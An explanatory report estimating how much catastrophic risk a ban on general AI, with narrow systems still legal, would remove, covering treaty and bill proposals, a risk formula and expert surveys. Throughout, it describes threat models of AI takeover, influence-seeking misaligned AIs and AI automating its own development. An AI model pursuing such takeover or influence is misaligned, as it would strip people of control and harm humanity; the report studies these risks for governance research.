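# How much catastrophic risk a ban on general AI would remove if narrow systems stayed legal

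## What a narrow-only regime would ban and permit

A narrow-only regime is an enforced international rule that forbids building general artificial intelligence above a set level but permits specialist AI, even when it outperforms every human in its field. Since about 2024, researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have drafted roughly this kind of rule in essays, a treaty text and national bills. The rationale is that most of the catastrophic danger lies in machines that could do nearly all the thinking people do, and that people could get most of what they want from AI without them. How much danger a ban would remove depends first on what it forbids, and the proposals differ on that more than their titles suggest.

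### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system is competent in one bounded field, where it may far exceed human ability, but it cannot take on arbitrary tasks. The usual scientific example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It can produce in minutes a structure that might take a laboratory months to work out, but it cannot write a letter. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish beats every living grandmaster but can only play chess.

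A general system is competent across most cognitive tasks, including tasks it was not built for. Today's frontier models, the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already fit that description. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, takes instructions in ordinary language and can write software, work through a proof or summarise a contract, though no engineer wrote a separate program for each job.

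Whether such models count as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a separate dispute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses AGI to mean systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains, and superintelligence to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Both terms require a level of skill as well as breadth. A model can meet neither standard and still be a general system, because breadth alone separates general from narrow.

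### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a finer distinction in *Engineering the future*, the chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human* on what to build instead of AGI. He sorts systems by three properties: autonomy (acting without step-by-step human direction), generality (the range of tasks) and capability (how well the system does them). He regards systems with only one of the three as the least problematic. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general, but has little autonomy or capability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman, but only at one board game.

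Aguirre would prohibit full AGI and superintelligence, which have all three properties at once, on the grounds that they can replace individual people and whole groups outright. If a system lacks one of the properties, people still have to supply the missing part by choosing its tasks, linking its outputs to other work or checking what it does.

Aguirre would allow many systems that combine two of the three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but he warns that they carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage. A passive "oracle", a highly capable general model that only answers questions, could still explain a dangerous procedure to someone who would carry it out. An autonomous, superhuman hacking program would also be dangerous, even though it is narrow.

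Aguirre therefore attaches conditions to what stays legal. People must stay closely involved in what a system does and make the key decisions. If a system acts alone, its developers must be able to state the probability of a given failure and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply such guarantees, though it now works only for short programs and simple properties. On whether society can manage powerful tools of this sort, his answer is "a clear...maybe", and only for tools about as powerful as today's most advanced systems. A narrow-only regime would let specialist systems keep improving, so they could exceed that limit.

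Keep The Future Human would also let developers combine several AI components and ordinary software into a highly general and highly capable composite system, provided no single component came close to AGI and people could monitor how the parts worked together. Such a system would have two of the three properties by design, so its safety would depend entirely on human control.

### Three versions of the ban

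People who speak of "banning AGI" or "banning superintelligence" may mean any of three rules, which differ in how much general capability they permit.

| Version | Specialist systems | Today's general models | Stronger general models, short of superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence-only ban | legal | legal | legal | banned |
| Freeze | legal | legal | banned | banned |
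| Rollback | legal | banned | banned | banned |

A superintelligence-only ban would restrict industry least, because developers could keep improving general models up to a capability limit above anything on the market. But it is hard to know where that limit is. Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will develop a dangerous capability, and that an AGI able to automate AI research could quickly lead to superintelligence. They conclude that development has to halt well before the level the ban is meant to prevent.

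A freeze stops the training of more capable general models but leaves existing ones running, so users would keep their current assistants and coding tools.

A rollback would leave only specialist systems on the market. Frontier models are already general, so people would lose systems they use every day at work, in school and at home. A rollback would also have to address models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because copies are already on private machines around the world. Of the three rules, only the rollback is literally narrow-only. No major proposal explicitly includes a rollback, although the wording of one American bill may come close.

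### Where the proposals fall

The shortest proposal is the statement on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban only on developing superintelligence, which would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement contains no thresholds or means of enforcement.

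Aguirre's plan is stricter, since it rules out full AGI too. It still falls short of a freeze, because *Keep The Future Human* would permit general systems "at human but not superhuman level". A company could improve its general models somewhat under that rule, as long as it did not combine high capability and breadth with autonomy. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, is closer to a freeze. It would ban superintelligence for twenty years and, to help prevent violations, would also limit how generally capable AI may become and forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems.

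The most detailed freeze is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council. The main limits apply to the amount of computing in a training run, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations:

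- The agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP a second.

Sixteen such chips running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about a week to reach 10^22. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so both times would be longer. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the range that requires approval, but it would be poorly suited to a prohibited run.

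The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models within any fixed compute limit, the agreement also restricts research that would make general models more capable, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a list. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be narrow, with explicit exceptions for application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. The halt would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades.

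The 10^24 limit thus restricts size, while the research restrictions and the exceptions address generality. A modest general model could be legal under the limit. It still fits a narrow-only regime better than this suggests. Aguirre observes that some of the most capable AI systems, such as those for scientific prediction and speech, are much narrower than language models and use far less computation than his own limits would allow.

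What a freeze would have to restrict also depends on when it starts. Scher and colleagues designed their 2025 rules to take effect before any model could substantially automate AI development. Once such a model exists, they say, governments must control how people run it as well as how developers train its successors. That moment may be near or past. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task. If it is right, a freeze that began now might have to restrict some uses of existing models, which would move it partway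 toward a rollback.

### The bills in Britain and the United States

Two national legislatures have bills on the subject. The British one comes from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. A British law alone would bind few frontier AI companies, most of which are American or Chinese.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Greg Casar is its sponsor in the House of Representatives. The two have defined superintelligence in different ways. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and to systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar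 Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or one able to destroy or disempower humanity. The summary's wording could cover a general system that only matches human performance, while the press release reads more like a ban on superintelligence alone.

The bill would also impose a temporary freeze alongside that permanent ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the freeze's terms in the House text. It would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, and a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold each year. Until the secretary's new department had its staff and safety rules in place, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet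 released. After that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Another clause goes further and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. In a hostile opinion piece for Reason, Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the systems frontier laboratories have today. The sponsors' own press release is good evidence for his view, since it states that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the bill would ban the strongest existing general models but leave weaker ones legal.

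A test based on dangerous traits could also forbid some narrow systems and permit some general ones. Casar said the bill would halt AI that can develop biochemical weapons, and a specialist biology model might be able to do that.

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both were still in committee in early November. They lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reported that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. That improves the prospects of some successor, but President Trump opposes sweeping federal controls. Casar has also spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement,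 in which AI designs better AI.

Even if Congress passed the act, it would be one country's law with an instruction to seek agreements abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The regime studied here therefore includes both countries from the start.

### Five sources of catastrophic risk

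Catastrophic risk here means the probability, over a stated period, of extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on the scale of hundreds of millions of deaths or more. Its five main sources need to be assessed separately because a ban on general systems may remove most of the risk from one and little from another.

- Takeover is the case in which AI systems permanently seize control from humans against human wishes.
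- Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass harm, for instance with a new biological weapon or a large cyberattack.
- Concentration of power occurs when a government, a company or a small group uses AI to gain control that the rest of society can no longer check or reverse.
- War becomes an AI risk when AI capabilities start or worsen a conflict between states, for example by undermining nuclear deterrence and so rewarding a first strike.
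- Gradual loss of human influence is the slow transfer of work and decisions to AI systems until people can no longer steer their economies and governments, without any one moment of seizure.

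## How to measure the risk a ban removes

To find the total effect of a ban, one has to add up its effects on the five sources. For each source we need to know how large the risk would be without a ban, how much of it a perfectly kept ban would remove, and how much of that gain would survive violations. Any new danger the ban creates then counts against it:

F = (Σ r_i · c_i · e_i − A) / R

F is the fraction of total AI risk that the ban removes on balance. Σ means a sum over the sources, and the other letters have these meanings:

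- r_i is the baseline risk from source i, meaning the probability that it causes a catastrophe over a stated period if there is no ban.
- c_i is coverage, the share of that risk that would vanish if everyone kept the ban.
- e_i is the share of the covered risk that the world still avoids after allowing for breakout, the arrival of a prohibited general system despite the ban.
- A is added risk, the AI-related danger that the ban itself creates, such as a war over enforcement.
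- R is the total baseline risk, the sum of all the r_i.

The headline reduction is the sum of r_i · c_i. The net reduction also includes e_i and subtracts A, and it can be negative if enforcement is dangerous enough.

### A worked example for takeover

Suppose the risk of an AI takeover in the next 20 years is 5% without a ban, and coverage is 0.95. A perfectly kept ban would remove 4.75 percentage points. Now suppose breakout has a 2% chance of happening each year and would restore the full 5% risk. The ban holds for all 20 years with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. The expected reduction is therefore 5 × 0.95 × 0.67, or about 3.2 points. If the ban adds no risk of its own, F is 63%. Of the 1.8 points that remain, 0.25 come from risk the ban never covered and the rest come from breakout.

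These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the yearly breakout chance. The ban would remove 3.9 points if that chance were 1%, but only 1.7 if it were 5%.

The example understates the risk the ban removes in one respect, because it assumes that a breakout in year 19 restores as much risk as one in year 1. If takeover risk builds up evenly and a breakout restores only the risk from the remaining years, e rises to about 0.8 and the reduction rises to 3.9 points.

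But the constant 2% may be too generous. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 months after two years. The monitoring needed to deter a secret advance eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries, and voluntary cooperation fails after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to about 32 months.

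Gan assumes the national payoffs, so those dates are not forecasts. Still, the mechanism gives reason to expect the chance of breakout to rise over time unless the regime also limits the growth of computing power. If the yearly chance in the worked example doubled to 4% after year five, the ban would last 20 years with probability 0.49 and remove 2.3 points of risk.

### Why adding the sources is approximate

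Adding the r_i treats each source of risk as if the others did not exist. But only one catastrophe can happen first, and some people a ban saves from a takeover would later die in a war or an engineered pandemic.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, avoids the problem with a standard method, which is to measure risk as a hazard. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Hazards can be added over time and across independent sources, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

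Suppose two independent sources would each cause a catastrophe with probability 50% if the other were absent. Each has a cumulative hazard of 0.69, so together they have 1.39, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe, rather than the 100% obtained by adding the two probabilities. If a ban eliminated one source, the probability would fall from 75% to 50%, a reduction of one third, but the formula for F would give a reduction of one half.

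The error from adding probabilities almost disappears when the risks are small. Sources of 5% and 3% combine to 7.85% rather than 8%, and eliminating the larger one removes about 62% of the total by either calculation. For estimates of takeover risk of 50% or more, it is more accurate to add hazards and convert the sum to a probability at the end.

Sources can also overlap because one disaster may need several causes. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, gives the example of a pandemic that would not end humanity's prospects alone but could if combined with other failures. If the r_i for misuse and the r_i for war both include the same combined disaster, the estimate may count the benefit of preventing it twice.

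There is also not always one correct way to divide the credit for a reduction in risk among its causes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three racing AI companies, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, to the same companies under a common speed rule, with a 4.1% chance. The companies race partly because they compete for a commercial prize and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Removing the competition before the other cause closes over 90% of the gap between the two probabilities. The average over both orders of removal is 65%, which implies that removing the competition second closes less than about 40%. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, so the two works are not independent evidence for that figure.

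### Risk removed and risk postponed

The takeover example stops after 20 years. If the ban expires then and companies build general AI soon afterwards, at the same 5% risk, the total risk over the longer period is about 5.2%. This is slightly worse than having no ban, because the world has also lived through 20 years of the small risk that the ban did not cover. F falls from 63% over 20 years to about −3% over the longer period.

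If safety research during the ban halved the later risk to 2.5%, the ban would remove about 1.5 points in the long run, and F would be 30%. A ban can therefore have a large F over a fixed period but little lasting benefit.

How much risk a ban removes depends mostly on what people learn during the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. A pause temporarily stops the danger from training, but the danger from existing models continues. If nobody learns anything and development later resumes along the same path, the pause has only lengthened exposure to existing models.

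The result is very different if safety research works. Gan's scenario starts from the same 75% probability of catastrophe and pauses for 12 months once AI has fully automated machine-learning engineering. During the pause, computing power moves from capability research to safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls by 60 percentage points if the knowledge gained remains fully useful for later models, and by 44 points if half of it fades. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, so these figures mainly show how much the result depends on that effect.

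The legal status of today's general models could affect how much people learn. Researchers could keep studying these models under a freeze, but they would need an exemption under a rollback, and without one safety research might slow considerably.

The risk a ban removes also depends on the rule for ending it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends a halt that would last until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. If governments kept to that condition, the postponed risk would be small by design. A ban of fixed length, such as the twenty-year ban in *A Narrow Path*, could end while the risk was still high, though governments could renew it.

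Fewer people favour a permanent ban than the word "ban" suggests. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, though they propose a treaty of unlimited duration and think building it in the near term would mean almost certain doom.

### What the ban is compared with

The ban in the takeover example leaves 1.8 percentage points of risk, 63% less than the 5% risk from an unregulated race. But governments could also regulate general AI without banning it, and the fair comparison may be with the risk under regulation.

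In the AI Futures Project's hypothetical example, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of irreversible takeover. The risk falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Cutting a 5% risk in the same proportion gives 2.7%. Compared with regulated development at that level, the ban removes only about 0.8 percentage points, a little under a third of the risk.

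A ban could even leave more risk than a cooperative safety programme. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, associates a 75% takeover risk with almost no dedicated safety effort and 7% with a ten-year safety programme under strong international cooperation. Scaled down to a 5% baseline, the programme would leave under 0.5 points of risk, less than a ban with a 2% yearly chance of breakout. This comparison somewhat favours the programme, because the 7% assumes that cooperation succeeds, whereas the ban's figure includes the chance of collapse. Cooperation could collapse too, so both estimates should include the chance of failure, whatever the baseline.

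The baseline also affects which risks a ban reduces. Barnett and Scher rate four risks (misuse, takeover, war and authoritarian lock-in) as low, medium or high under different government policies. They rate misuse as high under light regulation, but low under both a halt and a centralised US national project. Compared with the national project, a halt therefore reduces only the other three risks, which they rate as high under the project. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who favour a halt.

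All of this leaves out dangers that do not come from AI. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence would also carry risk, because people would still die of disease and old age, and other technologies would pose existential risks. He calculates that if people now have an average of 40 years left and would have 1,400 with a successful superintelligence, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below about 97%.

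That calculation concerns the lifespans of people alive today, so it does not contradict a high F. A ban could remove most AI risk and still shorten lives on Bostrom's assumptions. It could also prevent general AI from reducing other catastrophic risks. If general AI would have cut the risk of natural and engineered pandemics unrelated to AI by 0.5 points, the ban in the example would lower AI risk by 3.2 points but humanity's total risk by only 2.7.

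### Extinction or lesser catastrophe

So far, this report's definition of catastrophic risk has included disasters that humanity would survive. Counting only extinction would give more weight to takeover, if takeovers are more likely than other disasters to kill everyone.

The share of catastrophic risk that a ban removes depends on which outcomes count as catastrophic. Suppose takeover risk is 5% and misuse risk is 3%, and a perfectly kept ban would cover 95% of the takeover risk and 20% of the misuse risk. On the broad definition, the ban removes 5.35 of 8 points, or 67%. If extinction accounts for 4 of the 5 takeover points but only 0.3 of the 3 misuse points, the same coverage removes 90% of extinction risk. With a lower threshold, such as 10 million deaths, misuse might account for 9 points instead of 3, and the ban would remove 47% of the total.

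Comparing sources of risk by their share of the total also assumes that the catastrophes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, considers this reasonable for most existential catastrophes. The assumption is much less reasonable when the total includes both extinction and a war from which humanity could recover. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators use several thresholds, from catastrophic risk to extinction. Using several thresholds would also make estimates of what a ban achieves clearer.

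### When states would adopt a ban

The United States and China would give up a great deal by signing a narrow-only agreement, so they would probably sign only if the danger already looked high. Several proposals are explicitly conditional. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the capacity for a halt now and use it "if and when" there is enough political will. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments prepare to regulate in case the need becomes clear. IFP, an American think tank, proposes measures that begin only if automated AI research passes a danger threshold.

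Because of this selection, the average risk is the wrong baseline for a ban that states actually adopt. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI is very dangerous, with a 14% risk of takeover, and that otherwise the risk is 2%. The average takeover risk is then 5%. If misuse adds 3 percentage points in both cases, a perfectly kept ban with the coverage just described removes 67% of the average total risk, but 82% of the total risk in the dangerous case. Someone who asks what a ban would do, given that it exists, should use the higher figure.

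The calculation is different for someone deciding today whether to campaign for a ban. If states adopt a ban only in the dangerous case, and breakout remains at 2% a year, the ban removes 8.9 points of takeover risk in that case and none in the other. Averaged over both cases, it removes 2.2 of 5 points, or 44%, compared with 63% for a ban that states adopt in either case.

An estimate can also overstate a ban's benefit if it ignores the conditions under which governments would adopt one. A ban that follows a serious accident may start when models are already very capable and violations are easier. If that raises the yearly chance of a breakout from 2% to 4%, F for takeover falls from 63% to 42%. Governments frightened enough to sign a ban would probably also regulate strictly if negotiations failed, so an unregulated race is least plausible as a baseline when a ban is most likely.

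## How published estimates divide AI risk by source

To calculate how much a ban would reduce the total risk, we need each source's share of it, but most published estimates give only the total. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might expect all of it to come from takeover, or might expect two percentage points from each of the five sources. The same ban would remove nearly all the risk in the first case and perhaps half in the second.

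### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known estimates of total AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which asked each of its 2,778 respondents one of three questions about extinction. The general question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The second counted only catastrophes that result from human inability to control advanced AI, and the third counted only catastrophes within the next 100 years.

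*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. In the journal version of the study, Grace and her colleagues report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

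AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only slightly, to 18.3%. Across all three questions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

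The question about loss of control can't be used to split the total by source. The mean across all three questions was 18.2%, so the two restricted questions together must also have averaged about 18%. Taken literally, this would mean that almost all the risk comes from loss of control and falls within the next century, with hardly any left for misuse or war. It seems more likely that respondents have a rough sense of how dangerous AI is and report it whichever question they get.

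Another part of the same survey, however, is evidence against the idea that AI researchers in general see takeover as nearly the whole problem. AI Impacts asked respondents how concerned they were about various scenarios over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes. Between 69% and 72% felt that way about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control of populations, and about inequality. Only 46% felt that way about powerful AI with badly set goals. These percentages can't serve as weights because they measure concern, not probability. A person can worry about deepfakes because they are already common rather than because they might kill hundreds of millions.

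### Other totals

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) separates AI from other dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports his total as about a one in six chance of extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points from AI, but Ord's own category, existential catastrophe, also includes permanent collapse short of extinction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about 3 points from AI. AI makes up about 60% of the risk in both cases, but neither estimate divides the AI risk by what AI would do.

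The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is also now a historical source, because its forecasts predate ChatGPT. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament, 169 participants made forecasts between June and October 2022. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 were experts. The tournament is usually cited for its estimate of roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century.

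The International AI Safety Report lists threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. Such a list helps to make sure that no source is missing, but readers can't tell from it how much of the risk comes from each. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out that Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate covers only one type of scenario, and only up to 2070.

Current and former staff of AI companies have recently given much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation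 or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists these figures together and notes that they rest on different assumptions. The Los Angeles Times describes the researchers' main worry as an unintended loss of control, so most of them would presumably attribute a large share of the risk to takeover, though how large is guesswork.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress

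FRI's newer work divides the risk by how fast AI advances, which is closer to what a ban would change. The institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a May and June 2026 survey, it asked the panel for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people at today's population) within five years. That death toll is close to this report's threshold, but the question leaves out a takeover or dictatorship that most people survive.

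The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers from the experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If a ban turned the rapid world into the slow one, it would remove about 80% of the risk, whether measured to 2050 or to 2100. This is the closest thing to a direct expert estimate of how much risk a ban would remove, though FRI did not ask about a ban. The slow world differs from a narrow-only regime in two ways, which affect the estimate in opposite directions. Companies in the slow world could still build general AI after 2030, so some of its 2% risk by 2100 may come from systems that a lasting ban would prevent. On the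 other hand, specialist systems might be far more capable, and therefore more dangerous, under a narrow-only regime than in a world where all AI progresses slowly.

The 80% also assumes that progress would otherwise have been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts, on average, expect 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. This is a forecast of the panel members' opinions, not a plain probability of rapid progress, and the institute reworded its report after a critic pointed this out. If we nonetheless treat it as that probability and give every other case the slow-progress risk of 2%, the risk by 2100 is 3.8%. Guaranteed slow progress would lower it to 2%, a reduction of 48%. The reduction would be somewhat larger if we counted progress between slow and rapid separately, because it presumably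 carries more than 2% risk.

LEAP also has a little evidence on sources, but for much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Panel members most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next from military systems. Narrow systems could cause all of these, but that doesn't mean they are equally likely to cause a disaster millions of times larger.

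The panel also forecast authoritarian backsliding, which is relevant to concentration of power. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median forecast was no significant change. The experts therefore seem to think preventing rapid progress would help, but a country can become authoritarian and later recover, so these forecasts are weak evidence about permanent loss of political control.

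### The 2020 survey that divided the total

One survey asked directly for the shares. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), whose results are in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each person to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a remainder:

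- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Clarke and colleagues called this "Superintelligence", after the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
- Developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence. Once the AIs are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. This scenario and the previous one come from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*.
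- Humans fight a war that destroys humanity's prospects and would not have done so without developments in AI.
- People deliberately misuse AI, outside such a war.

For each of the five named scenarios, the median answer was between 10% and 12.5% and the mean was between 15% and 18%. For "other scenarios", the median was 20% and the mean was 25%. Judging by these averages, the researchers thought war or misuse was about as likely to be the cause as the hostile superintelligence that had dominated the literature. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total.

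Few respondents spread their probability this evenly across the scenarios. Sixty-four percent gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each, concentrating their probability on the others. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular researcher would expect from a ban, because it combines the estimates of people who expect takeover with those of people who expect war.

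The respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

### A larger panel with a lower threshold

The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 kinds of AI risk on a common scale. The researchers surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may change their answers. Each expert estimated how severe the harm from risks within their own expertise would be by 2030. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

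If governments and companies carry on as they are, the mean estimated probability of catastrophe is 21.5% from dangerous capabilities, 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from centralisation of power, about 17% from misalignment and 16.6% from competition between developers or states. With "pragmatic" safety measures, the estimates fall to about 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for centralisation of power and 9% for misalignment.

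The figures from Saeri and colleagues cannot be added because one disaster may belong to several categories. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from a criminal or from the AI. Competition mostly makes other disasters more likely. Leaving out those two categories gives a rough split of 30% for misalignment, 38% for weapons and cyberattacks and 32% for centralised power. The split is nearly the same with pragmatic measures.

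This split leaves out gradual loss of influence. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a related risk as delegating key decisions to AI in ways that may leave people disempowered. The panel rated this risk, but it was not among the five most severe. The power category is also broader than this report's, since it includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

Misalignment has a smaller share here than in the 2020 survey, where the three misalignment scenarios make up about 45% of the mean. The lower threshold probably accounts for some of the difference, since a cyberattack that costs $100 billion counts as a catastrophe for the Delphi panel but is far from existential. The short horizon also matters, because a takeover by 2030 requires rapid progress, while people can attempt a cyberattack with existing systems.

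### What a narrow-only regime would cover

The table combines the 2020 survey's weights with estimates of the ban's coverage. Means of 15% for each named scenario and 25% for the remainder add up to 100% and fit the ranges that Clarke and colleagues published. The coverage ranges are rough judgments, not survey results, and assume full compliance with the ban. The table also has a row for concentration of power, which the survey did not list separately.

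| Scenario | Weight | Does the regime cover it? | Coverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hostile superintelligence | 15% | Fully | 95–100% | World domination takes broad ability, which the regime forbids |
| Several influence-seeking AIs | 15% | Almost fully | 85–100% | Specialists lack the breadth to replace humans, but could fail together in vital infrastructure |
| AIs pursue easy-to-measure goals | 15% | Partly | 30–70% | Trading, advertising and credit systems can pursue the wrong measure and stay legal |
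| War | 15% | Hardly at all | 10–30% | Targeting, detection and cyberattack systems can be narrow |
| Misuse | 15% | Partly | 20–60% | Amateurs lose a general adviser, but experts keep specialist tools |
| Concentration of power | Not asked | Partly | 20–50% | A ruler would still need many human officials, but could watch them with narrow systems |
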